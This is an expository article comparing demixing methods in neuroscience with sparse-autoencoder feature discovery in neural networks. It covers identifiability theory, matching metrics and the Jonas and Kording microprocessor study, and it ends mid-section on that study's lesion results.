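# Validating Discovered Features in Policy Networks and Language Models: Lessons from Demixing Neural Data

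## What demixing does, and what it means for a component to be real

Demixing means splitting a recorded mixture into the separate signals that presumably produced it. Neuroscientists need it because most of their instruments pick up many cells at once. They have tried principal component analysis, independent component analysis, non-negative matrix factorization and many variants, and have learned much about how such methods go wrong. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now use closely related methods, above all the sparse autoencoder, to look for meaningful parts inside language models, game-playing agents and robot controllers. In both fields the method returns a list of components, each a pattern and its strength at every moment, and researchers have to decide which are real.

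### Two mixtures

In calcium imaging, an experimenter films neurons that carry a fluorescent indicator, which brightens when a cell fires. A pixel in the film may lie inside two or more neurons, and then, as *Deconvolution of calcium imaging data using marked point processes* explains, it records the sum of their signals. *A structured matrix factorization framework for large scale calcium imaging data analysis* (Pnevmatikakis, Gao and colleagues, 2014) says this overlap occurs because the camera flattens a three-dimensional volume onto a two-dimensional image, or because the microscope cannot resolve neighbouring cells. Some methods draw a hard outline around each neuron and assign every pixel to at most one of them. *maskNMF* calls this segmentation and keeps the word "demix" for methods that let several cells contribute to the same pixel.

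The counterpart in a network is a unit (an artificial neuron) that responds to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to excite this unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it is not picking up some subtle property that cats and cars share. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reports a unit in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Neuroscientists call a similar property of real neurons mixed selectivity. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) gives the example of dopamine neurons that encode both the value and the salience of a stimulus.

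A policy network is a neural network that maps observations to actions, such as a board position to a move, or camera images and joint angles to motor commands. Between input and output are layers of units much like those in an image classifier. Each observation produces a list of numbers in each layer, called the layer's activations. Demixing uses the same arithmetic whether the network outputs a word or a move.

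### One equation, several extra conditions

Both problems fit the model $X \approx WH$, or entry by entry

$$X_{nt} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{nk}H_{kt}.$$

Mackevicius, Bahle and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience*, write the factorization $X \approx WH$ for a recording of $N$ neurons at $T$ moments. Each of the $K$ columns of $W$ is a pattern across the neurons, and the matching row of $H$ gives the times and strengths at which that pattern occurs. For a calcium movie, the rows of $X$ are pixels, a column of $W$ is one cell's footprint in the image, and a row of $H$ is that cell's activity over time. Pnevmatikakis and colleagues add terms for background light and noise. For a network layer, the rows of $X$ are units and the columns are inputs, such as board positions or fragments of text. A column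 of $W$ is a direction in the space of activations, and a row of $H$ records how strongly that direction is present for each input. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, write the sparse autoencoder in the same form with different letters. The two fields differ more in vocabulary than in mathematics. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, list "sources" in independent component analysis and "features" in network research as names for the same thing.

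A three-pixel movie shows the difficulty. Pixel 1 receives light only from neuron A, pixel 2 only from neuron B, and pixel 3 equally from both, so the footprints are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. Suppose A and B fire independently and equally often. The true footprints $W$ and activity $H$ reproduce the movie exactly, but so do infinitely many other pairs of matrices, because $(WM)(M^{-1}H) = WH$ for any invertible $M$. Each demixing method therefore adds a condition that leaves one answer, or at least fewer.

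Principal component analysis (PCA) adds the requirement that the columns of $W$ be perpendicular to one another, and so must the rows of $H$. No other product with the same number of components has a smaller squared error. But the two true footprints overlap in pixel 3, so they aren't perpendicular, and PCA can't return them. It returns patterns proportional to $(1,1,2)$, the sum of the two footprints, and $(1,-1,0)$, footprint A minus footprint B. *Review on data analysis methods for mesoscale neural imaging in vivo* describes the general weakness of PCA for separating cells as the fact that every principal component may contain information from several of them.

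Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for time courses that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. This is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The time courses that PCA finds here are proportional to A+B and A−B, which are uncorrelated. But if each neuron is either on or off, they are not independent, because a sum of 2 means that both neurons are on and the difference must be 0. The activities of A and B are independent of each other in this example. The assumption of independence is ICA's weak point, because neurons that tend to fire together violate it, and so do features that tend to appear in the same sentence.

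Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no entry of $W$ or $H$ below zero. This suits camera data, since light and calcium don't come in negative amounts, and it rules out "A minus B". Whether only the true footprints remain depends on the data. The usual algorithms improve $W$ and $H$ step by step and can get stuck in a local minimum, so Mackevicius and colleagues advise running them several times and comparing the results. Plain NMF doesn't work on a layer whose activations take both signs.

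### More features than dimensions

A calcium movie has far more pixels than neurons, whereas a network layer may represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this superposition. An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can store features along those directions, but the features then interfere, so one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. The paper demonstrates superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data and says it is unclear whether the result extends to large ones.

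*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, which encodes two on-or-off features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Positive $h$ means the first is on, and negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is independently on 1% of the time, this simple decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, whereas the best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are. Three features fit into two dimensions similarly, with directions 120° apart. A single active feature can be recovered exactly, but three equally active ones sum to zero, the same as when none is active. So in superposition, working out $H$ requires assuming that few features are active at a time, even when $W$ is known perfectly.

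A polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features on perpendicular directions, each aligned with one unit, and rotate both directions by 45°. Both units then respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't overlap.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds sparsity and allows more directions than dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector of strengths $z$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from it:

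$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right],$$

where the first term penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes the total strength in use, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, and $z$ is often 16, 32 or 64 times as long as $x$. In terms of $X \approx WH$, the decoder matrix is $W$ and the vectors $z$, side by side, form $H$. The strengths are non-negative as in NMF, but the directions can have entries of either sign. Some variants replace the penalty with a hard limit: TopK, for instance, keeps the $k$ largest strengths and zeroes the rest. Everything then rests on a premise, which Korznikov and colleagues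 state openly before testing it, that good reconstruction plus sparsity will push the learned directions towards the network's own.

### Four questions in one

"Is this component real?" runs together at least four questions.

1. Does the component match a true source? To find out, one needs ground truth, that is, knowledge of the sources from outside the method.
2. Is it the only answer the data allow, under the method's assumptions? This is the question of identifiability.
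3. Would the method have returned something just as good from data with nothing there? The test is to run it on a null system, which lacks the structure in question.
4. Does the system use it? The usual test is to remove or change the component and see what happens to behaviour.

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. PCA on the three-pixel movie gives the same two components on every run, apart from sign, and its assumptions allow no others, but the component "A minus B" is still not a cell. PCA also returns a set of perpendicular components from pure noise. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point that identifiability is about what one can recover invariantly, "not about what entities exist".

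Whether the network uses a component is also separate from the other criteria. Joshi and colleagues mention cases where a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) reads a property accurately, but pushing the activations along the same direction doesn't reliably change the network's behaviour. Conversely, pushing along a direction that blends two features will change whatever either of them affects, so an effect on behaviour doesn't show that the direction is a single feature. Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six levels of claim from "some decoder can detect the feature" to an explanation that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

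The evidence from the two fields covers the four unevenly. Recordings with independently known spikes can show whether a component matches a neuron, but not what the animal does with that neuron's activity. Retraining an SAE from a new random seed gives evidence about uniqueness, and switching off a latent in a robot's controller gives evidence about use.

### Measuring a match

The commonest score is explained variance, the share of the data's variation that the components reproduce:

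$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a method that does no better than always guessing the mean. It measures how well the components together reconstruct the data, not whether each component is correct. The two wrong PCA components have an explained variance of 1 because their sum reproduces the noiseless three-pixel movie exactly.

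To compare the parts, we use cosine similarity, the inner product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and researchers often ignore the sign. PCA's "both cells" pattern has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with either true footprint, and its "A minus B" pattern has 0.5.

Comparing whole sets of directions also requires deciding which returned direction to compare with which true one, since the latents of an SAE come in no particular order. Suppose the true directions are $a=(1,0,0)$, $b=(0,1,0)$ and $c=(0,0,1)$, and a method returns $(1,0,0)$, $(0.96,0.28,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. If we match each returned direction to its nearest true one, the cosines are 1, 0.96 and 1, which average 0.99, even though two of the three are matched to $a$ and none to $b$. One-to-one matching uses each true direction at most once, and the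 Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine. Here it pairs the second returned direction with $b$, at a cosine of 0.28, and the average drops to 0.76.

Song and colleagues take this average (with signs ignored) from the ICA literature, where it is called the mean correlation coefficient. The same formula can compare a learned dictionary with the truth or with another learned dictionary, and these two questions are easy to confuse. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a latent as shared between two SAEs if its encoder and decoder directions both match it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Any such cutoff is a judgement call. A direction exactly halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each, just above this cutoff.

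*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares latents by their directions, when they are active, and how removing each one changes the network's output. It proves that direction and activity can disagree totally, even when reconstruction is exact. Two latents can share a direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. Perpendicular directions can even have the same effect on the output if the later layers map them to the same place.

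### Cells and features

A network is much easier to observe and manipulate than a brain. Anthropic points out that an experimenter can record every unit at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. The recordings contain no camera noise or light from unseen cells below the focal plane. Experimenters can therefore routinely test whether a network uses a component, whereas such tests are slow and incomplete in an animal.

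A network may have nothing equivalent to a cell. When a method returns a footprint from a calcium movie, either a neuron is at that spot or it isn't, and a better microscope or an electrode can show which. It is not obvious what could show whether a feature is real. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. "Any function of the input" is too loose, because it makes cat-plus-car as good a feature as cat. "A property that humans understand" is too narrow, because a network might discover some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit", and admitted that this is slightly circular.

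People disagree about how much that matters. Olah and colleagues proposed, deliberately speculatively, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and compared the idea to early cell theory. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of atomic features, and Paulo and Belrose prefer to speak of a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Song and colleagues reply that separate training runs can largely agree, given suitable design choices. That would answer the objection about uniqueness, but two runs can agree on a pattern that corresponds to nothing in particular, as happens when PCA finds "A minus B".

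A known truth to check components against is sometimes available, and sometimes missing, for both brains and machines. An independent component of an EEG recording isn't a physical unit like a cell, and neither is the "value" part of a dopamine neuron's response. Ba, whose group extracts such parts with a sparse autoencoder, asks whether they are really the ground-truth components. With machines, a researcher can build artificial activations from directions chosen in advance, or study a network that plays a board game, where the position of every piece is known. But a network can play well without representing the board square by square, so knowing the board doesn't establish what the network represents.

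## When a decomposition has only one answer

When nobody can check the true sources directly, the next best evidence is a proof that the decomposition is unique. If the data and a stated set of assumptions allow only one decomposition, and the assumptions are true, then that decomposition must recover the true sources. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the assumptions are true. Uniqueness proofs exist for ICA, NMF and sparse coding, and since 2025 for some sparse autoencoders.

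### What fit leaves open

In the three-pixel movie, a good fit wasn't enough to determine the true footprints, because $WH = (WR)(R^{-1}H)$ for any invertible matrix $R$. This is harmless if $R$ only reorders the components or multiplies each by a constant, since only their order and units change. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls a factorization identifiable when no other changes are possible. The harmful matrices, such as rotations, blend components, and every uniqueness theorem rules them out by adding an assumption that a blend would violate.

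### Independent sources

Suppose two independent sources are both Gaussian with variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to $e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, so the data form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The rotated coordinates are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, so no amount of data will reveal the original axes.

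Let each source be uniform between −1 and 1. The cloud is a square, and turning it by 45° destroys the independence, for the same reason that A+B and A−B weren't independent in the movie. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the mixing is linear and loses no information, and the sources are independent with at most one of them Gaussian, the answer is unique up to order and scale (including sign). One Gaussian is allowed because blending it with a non-Gaussian source makes the resulting signals dependent. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, rederive the result by narrowing the possibilities in steps. Linear mixing allows every invertible $R$, independence with unit variance restricts these to rotations and reflections, and non-Gaussianity leaves only the reorderings.

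Network features that are zero most of the time are far from Gaussian, so the assumption of non-Gaussian sources is reasonable for them. The assumption that they are independent is much harder to justify. The theorem also assumes no more sources than measured channels, which superposition violates.

### Non-negative factors

NMF rules out some blends because they would produce negative entries, but it need not rule out all of them. Take

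$$X=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both factorizations are exact and non-negative. In one, each component lights both pixels, and in the other, each pixel has its own component.

If $X$ is the identity matrix instead, there is only one answer up to order and scale. Its top right entry is $W_{11}H_{12}+W_{12}H_{22}=0$. Neither product can be negative, so both must be zero, and any component that includes pixel 1 is inactive at moment 2. The same argument applies to the bottom left entry, so each component has one pixel and one moment.

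In 2003, David Donoho and Victoria Stodden gave the first general conditions for a non-negative decomposition to be unique. They considered a library of images assembled from parts, such as a figure whose limbs can each take several positions. The parts are unique if each image is a non-negative sum of parts, every part in every position lights a pixel that nothing else does, and the library contains every combination of positions.

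The argument is simplest when each component has a pixel that no other component covers and a moment when no other component is active. At the moment when only component $k$ is active, the alternative time courses $R^{-1}H$ are a positive multiple of column $k$ of $R^{-1}$. These time courses must be non-negative, so $R^{-1}$ has no negative entries. At the pixel that only component $k$ covers, the alternative patterns $WR$ are a positive multiple of row $k$ of $R$, so $R$ has no negative entries for the same reason. A non-negative matrix with a non-negative inverse can only reorder and rescale the components.

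Pure samples for one factor don't guarantee a unique factorization. Our $X$ also equals $X$ times the identity, and in that factorization each component is active alone at some moment. This forces $R^{-1}$ to be non-negative, but $R$ need not be, and $R^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ gives the first factorization above. Getting uniqueness from the time courses alone requires a further rule for choosing among the solutions. *Blind Audio Source Separation with Minimum-Volume Beta-Divergence NMF* (2019) proves uniqueness for a model that favors the patterns enclosing the smallest volume. With each pattern scaled to sum to 1, the three choices of $W$ have determinants 1/9 (for $X$ itself), 1/3 and 1 (for the identity), so the rule selects $X$, even if one of the other choices is the true one.

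*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) says that most data sets don't have a pure pixel and a pure moment for every component. The weaker "sufficiently scattered" condition is easy to picture for three components. When the activity at each moment is written as proportions, it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure moments. Pure samples put a point at every corner, but sufficient scattering requires only that the smallest convex shape around the points contain the triangle's inscribed circle, along with a mild regularity condition. Moments with two components active in a 3:1 ratio, in all six arrangements, satisfy it even though no component is ever active alone, while a 3:2 ratio is too evenly mixed. If both factors are sufficiently scattered, plain NMF has one answer. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints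 and Regularizations* (2024) cautions that $W$ often fails to meet the condition when the patterns aren't sparse.

The three-pixel movie passes even the stricter test, since each neuron has a private pixel and sometimes fires alone. But suppose that neuron A never fires without B. Apart from dark frames, the movie then contains only B's footprint $(0,1,1)$ and the joint image $(1,1,2)$. NMF must return $(0,1,1)$ as one pattern, but the other can be A's true footprint $(1,0,1)$, the joint image, or anything in between. Only B's footprint is therefore identifiable. Of the time courses, only A's is identifiable, because a second pattern that includes part of B's footprint also accounts for some of B's activity.

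If a matrix has a unique factorization, factorizing a noisy version of the matrix gives a noisy estimate of that factorization. Cichocki, Mørup and colleagues (2008) summarize this result, by Hans Laurberg and co-authors, in *Advances in Nonnegative Matrix and Tensor Factorization*.

### Sparse codes

Sparse coding does without independence and allows more components than channels. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when it still has one answer. Each data point is $y=Aa$, where the dictionary $A$ has $m$ columns and the code $a$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. They require that different codes never give the same data:

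$$Aa_1=Aa_2 \;\Rightarrow\; a_1=a_2 \quad\text{for all } k\text{-sparse } a_1,a_2.$$

This "spark condition" means that any $2k$ columns of $A$ are linearly independent. Three directions 120° apart in a plane satisfy it for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$, because the sum of any two is minus the third. Requiring nonnegative strengths would remove that particular ambiguity.

The samples must also cover enough combinations of active features. The proof is short for $k=1$. Every sample is a multiple of one column of $A$, so any other dictionary that fits the samples must have a column parallel to each column of $A$. Two columns of $A$ can't be parallel to the same column of the other dictionary, since they would then be parallel to each other, which violates the spark condition. The other dictionary is therefore $A$ with its columns reordered and rescaled.

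For $k=2$, samples with the same two features active fill out a plane. Given enough of them, any other dictionary that fits them with two columns per sample must contain two columns spanning that plane. These samples determine the plane but not the feature directions within it. Overlaps between planes determine the directions. For example, the plane of $a$ and $b$ meets the plane of $a$ and $c$ only along the line of $a$. If $a$ only ever appears with $b$, no other plane contains that line, so the direction of $a$ remains undetermined.

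Drawing $k+1$ random samples from every possible combination of $k$ active features is enough to guarantee a unique decomposition. With 16 features and 3 active, that means 560 combinations and 2,240 samples. A modest autoencoder with 4,096 latents and 40 active has more than $10^{96}$ combinations. Fewer samples may be enough, but no body of text comes close to meeting this bound.

The theorem holds for any algorithm that reconstructs the data with sparse codes. To illustrate it, Hillar and Sommer compressed small patches of photographs to half their dimension with a random matrix and ran sparse coding on the result. The learned dictionary looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the striped patterns, called Gabor functions, that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. They had proposed this setup as a model of one brain area decoding signals from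 another through a narrow bundle of fibres.

### Nonlinear mixtures, and whether time can help

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the mixing may be nonlinear, requiring the sources to be independent barely narrows down the possible answers. For example, rotating each point in the round Gaussian cloud about the origin, by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged. The new coordinates are still independent, but each is now a nonlinear mixture of both sources. The same method works for any independent continuous sources, because stretching each axis unevenly can first make them Gaussian.

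Klindt and colleagues argue that a network may already have done the nonlinear part of the demixing. In their theory, a network trained to classify represents the variables behind its data up to a linear map, if training reaches the optimum and the representation loses no information. They showed a vision network pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of both together. The activations for the two separate pictures added up to roughly the activations for the combined one. Ten further examples showed the same effect, which was absent from the raw pixels. This is a small sample, and the theorem concerns classifiers, so it doesn't automatically extend to a policy trained by trial and error.

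Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues restored uniqueness in 2020 with an auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity such as a time index or a label. The sources must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must change with it in enough different ways. For example, two Gaussian sources in a linear mixture might both have variance 1 in one episode, and variances 1 and 4 in another. Any rotation keeps the coordinates independent in the first episode, but the second episode rules out all rotations except multiples of 90°, because the others make the coordinates correlated.

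An agent's time steps or episodes seem to be good candidates because frozen weights keep the mixing fixed while the positions differ between openings and endgames. Training checkpoints are unsuitable because the weights change between them. But features must also be independent within each time step, and at move 30 of a chess game, having a queen is still correlated with having attacking chances. The features must also change differently from one another. If both variances had quadrupled in the second episode, the rotation would have remained undetectable. Finally, the theorem applies only when there are no more sources than channels. Time might therefore help to separate a few quantities that vary on different schedules, but it is unlikely to determine the directions of thousands of features in superposition.

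### Features that travel together

In a language model or a game, many features occur only alongside others. Suppose a network has a direction $b$ for "dog" and a perpendicular direction $a$ for "Border Collie", each with strength 1 when present. A text about a Border Collie gives $a+b$, and a text about any other dog gives $b$. The direction $a$ therefore never appears without $b$, like the neuron that never fires alone.

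Here a sparse autoencoder's loss is lower for a wrong dictionary than for the true one. With the true directions, its sparsity penalty (the sum of the strengths) is 2 for a Border Collie and 1 for other dogs. If it learns $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b$ instead, reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty for a Border Collie drops to 1.41. The "dog" latent then does not activate on Border Collies, a fault known as feature absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) also uses dog breeds as its example, and proves that nested concepts make absorption possible in a wide family of such methods.

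Uniqueness also depends on the size of the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer compare dictionaries with the same number of columns, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Even if features $a$ and $b$ each occur alone as well as together, an autoencoder with a spare latent can still lower its sparsity penalty by using that latent to represent the combination.

### The one-pass encoder

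Even with the right dictionary, finding the code for a data point means choosing the best $k$ columns, which is a hard search problem. A sparse autoencoder instead uses one matrix multiplication and a threshold. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this shortcut can't always find the right code, even when that code is unique. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap.

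Suppose a layer has $M$ dimensions and $N>M$ features, any two of which may be active together. To recover the features' strengths correctly every time, the encoder row for each feature must respond to that feature and not to any other. The product of encoder and dictionary would then be the $N\times N$ identity matrix, which has rank $N$. But the product passes through only $M$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $M$, and no encoder matrix can meet this requirement.

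In small synthetic tests with the true dictionary supplied, an encoder with a hidden layer matched the true codes nearly 10% better than the standard one-pass encoder, and optimizing each code separately did best. O'Neill and colleagues then trained encoders on activations from GPT-2 Small. They had another language model describe each latent and predict from the description when it would be active. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the standard one. Iterative sparse coding, which should infer codes best, also scored about 0.6, though they say they did not tune it well. Better inference may therefore not explain the higher score, and the network may not use a latent even if it is easy to describe.

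### Theorems for sparse autoencoders

Squires and Ravikumar show that dictionary learning is identifiable under a spark condition, and note that the ordinary autoencoder lacks this guarantee because nothing restricts its decoder. Song and colleagues try to supply the missing condition for TopK autoencoders by arguing that training pushes them towards exact $k$-sparsity, zero error and a "round-trip" property, meaning that decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code. The round-trip property implies the spark condition, and identifiability then follows from Hillar and Sommer's theorem if the dictionary sizes match and there is enough coverage.

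But by the dimension count above, no one-pass encoder with more latents than dimensions and $k\geq 2$ can make an exact round trip, so no standard TopK autoencoder can meet these premises exactly. The premises may hold well enough in practice, and Song and colleagues recovered almost the whole dictionary in a small synthetic test, but the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery when the premises hold only approximately.

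*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids the problem by taking the limit in which at most one feature is active at a time. In that limit, the one-pass encoder suffices and the solution is unique. The theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the heavy superposition that autoencoders with 16 or more latents per dimension are meant to undo.

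Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, don't need to know the number of features, but they assume that features are sparse, seldom occur together and have nearly perpendicular directions. They propose a training method that adjusts each latent's bias until the latent is active about as often as intended, and prove that the method recovers the features when the data come from their model. Few of these uniqueness results cover both the training procedure and the ideal solution.

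Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) make the most realistic assumptions in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They impose conditions only on the combinations that occur in the data, rather than on all $10^{96}$. Directions active in any two observed inputs must be close to perpendicular, strengths must vary enough, no two latents may always appear together, and reconstruction must be good on almost every input. Two autoencoders that meet these conditions have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, and the difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, since the same activation can sometimes be written in several ways with a fixed dictionary.

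Their definition of identifiability compares one trained autoencoder with another and doesn't refer to true features. In the dog example, the absorbed dictionary meets their co-occurrence condition because its two latents are never active together. The true dictionary doesn't meet it because "Border Collie" never appears without "dog". The theorem could therefore guarantee that the absorbed version is stable.

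### Not unique, or not found

Training can also get stuck on a wrong dictionary even when a unique right answer exists. Tang and colleagues give a minimal example with two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. Suppose latent 1 responds to both features and latent 2 to neither. The error is then smallest when latent 1 outputs the average, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, for either feature. The gradient is zero at this point, so training stops with a loss of 1, although the correct solution has a loss of 0.

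When both latents can be active at once and there is no sparsity penalty, the loss can be exactly zero even though the latents are wrong. Suppose latent 1 responds to both features and writes $(0,1)$, while latent 2 responds only to the first and writes $(1,-1)$. An optimizer can't improve on this solution because the objective doesn't penalize it. Tang and colleagues' general result about zero-loss solutions also concerns only reconstruction error, so an added penalty may exclude some of those solutions or, as with the dogs, favour a wrong one.

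Restarts can help when an optimizer is stuck, but a decomposition that isn't unique needs further assumptions or outside information. Tang and colleagues found that reinitializing dead latents while training on Llama 3.1 8B lowered the final loss. They also added outside information by tying some latents to known feature directions, which raised a TopK autoencoder's recovery of the other features on synthetic data from 84.9% to 87.6%.

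*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates estimation error, which includes variation between samples and seeds, from non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data helps with the first problem but does not resolve the second. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction explicit in a theorem. To show that autoencoders trained on part of the data and on all of it converge on the same features, the paper has to assume both that the ideal solution is unique and that training approaches it, and more data guarantees neither.

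It is harder to tell which failure has occurred in a real network. Nelson and colleagues replaced the one-pass encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. On synthetic data, retrained dictionaries then agreed almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.999. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the new encoder cut the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement between dictionaries fell from 0.858 to 0.797. They conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimization. That may be right, but if the only problem were failure to reach a unique optimum, we would expect agreement to rise as error fell. Pythia's activations may lack the sparse, randomly combined features that the synthetic data was built to have.

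*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still calls identifiability a "stubborn issue" and says that strongly overlapping feature directions are probably unavoidable in large language models. It describes one way around the problem, constraining the network's own activations to be sparse combinations of nearly perpendicular directions. This largely preserves performance and brings the decomposition closer to unique, but it can't help with a network already trained without the constraint.

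## A microprocessor analysed with neuroscience methods

Nobody can check all the assumptions behind a uniqueness proof in a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscientists' usual methods on a machine that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 group had removed the casing from several of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation based on this map gives the state of every transistor at every moment and is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation had no joystick, so the games only started up.

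Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, these parts include an adder and some registers, which hold eight bits each. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Engineering students learn this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording tested how much of it they could recover from recordings and lesions.

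### Components that match real signals

Jonas and Kording applied NMF to the states of all 3,510 transistors over the first 100,000 time steps of Space Invaders and extracted six components. They correlated each component's time course with 25 chip signals of known purpose. One component followed the chip's clock, another followed a second clock signal half a cycle out of phase with the first, and a third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

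The matches are believable, since the 6502 uses a two-phase clock, but the procedure favored the method. Jonas and Kording chose six components by hand because six gave the most interpretable results, and they displayed the matches that were easiest to interpret. Comparing six components with 25 signals gives 150 correlations, and because much of the chip runs in step with the clock, some were likely to be high whatever the factorization returned. Jonas and Kording describe no shuffled control for these correlations, although they use one elsewhere in the paper.

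Even so, they think the result gives little insight. A clock component would turn up in almost any clocked chip, even one with an entirely different instruction set. The read-write signal shows when the chip writes to memory, but not what it writes or how it computed that value. A causal test would not have helped either. Stopping the clock stops the chip, so the clock component matches a real variable that the system depends on, but we still don't know how the processor adds two numbers.

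Part of the trouble is that NMF only adds things up. Take the simplest piece of an adder, with two input bits $A$ and $B$ and an output $S$ that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For the four possible inputs, the three signals are

$$\begin{pmatrix}A\\B\\S\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&1&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the four inputs are equally common, $S$ is uncorrelated with $A$ and with $B$. The matrix has rank 3, so an exact factorization needs three components, as many as for three unrelated signals. The factorization doesn't show that $A$ and $B$ together determine $S$. Jonas and Kording mention this limitation and add that the chip's functions form a hierarchy, which a flat list of components can't express.

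A correlation can also suggest the wrong variable. A few transistors switched at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons in the visual system are tuned to a stimulus. Jonas and Kording plotted five of these transistors and knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to brightness. They suspect that both the switching rate and the brightness varied with the stage of the game.

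### The "Donkey Kong transistors"

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first frame. The lesion made no difference for 1,565 transistors. For 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

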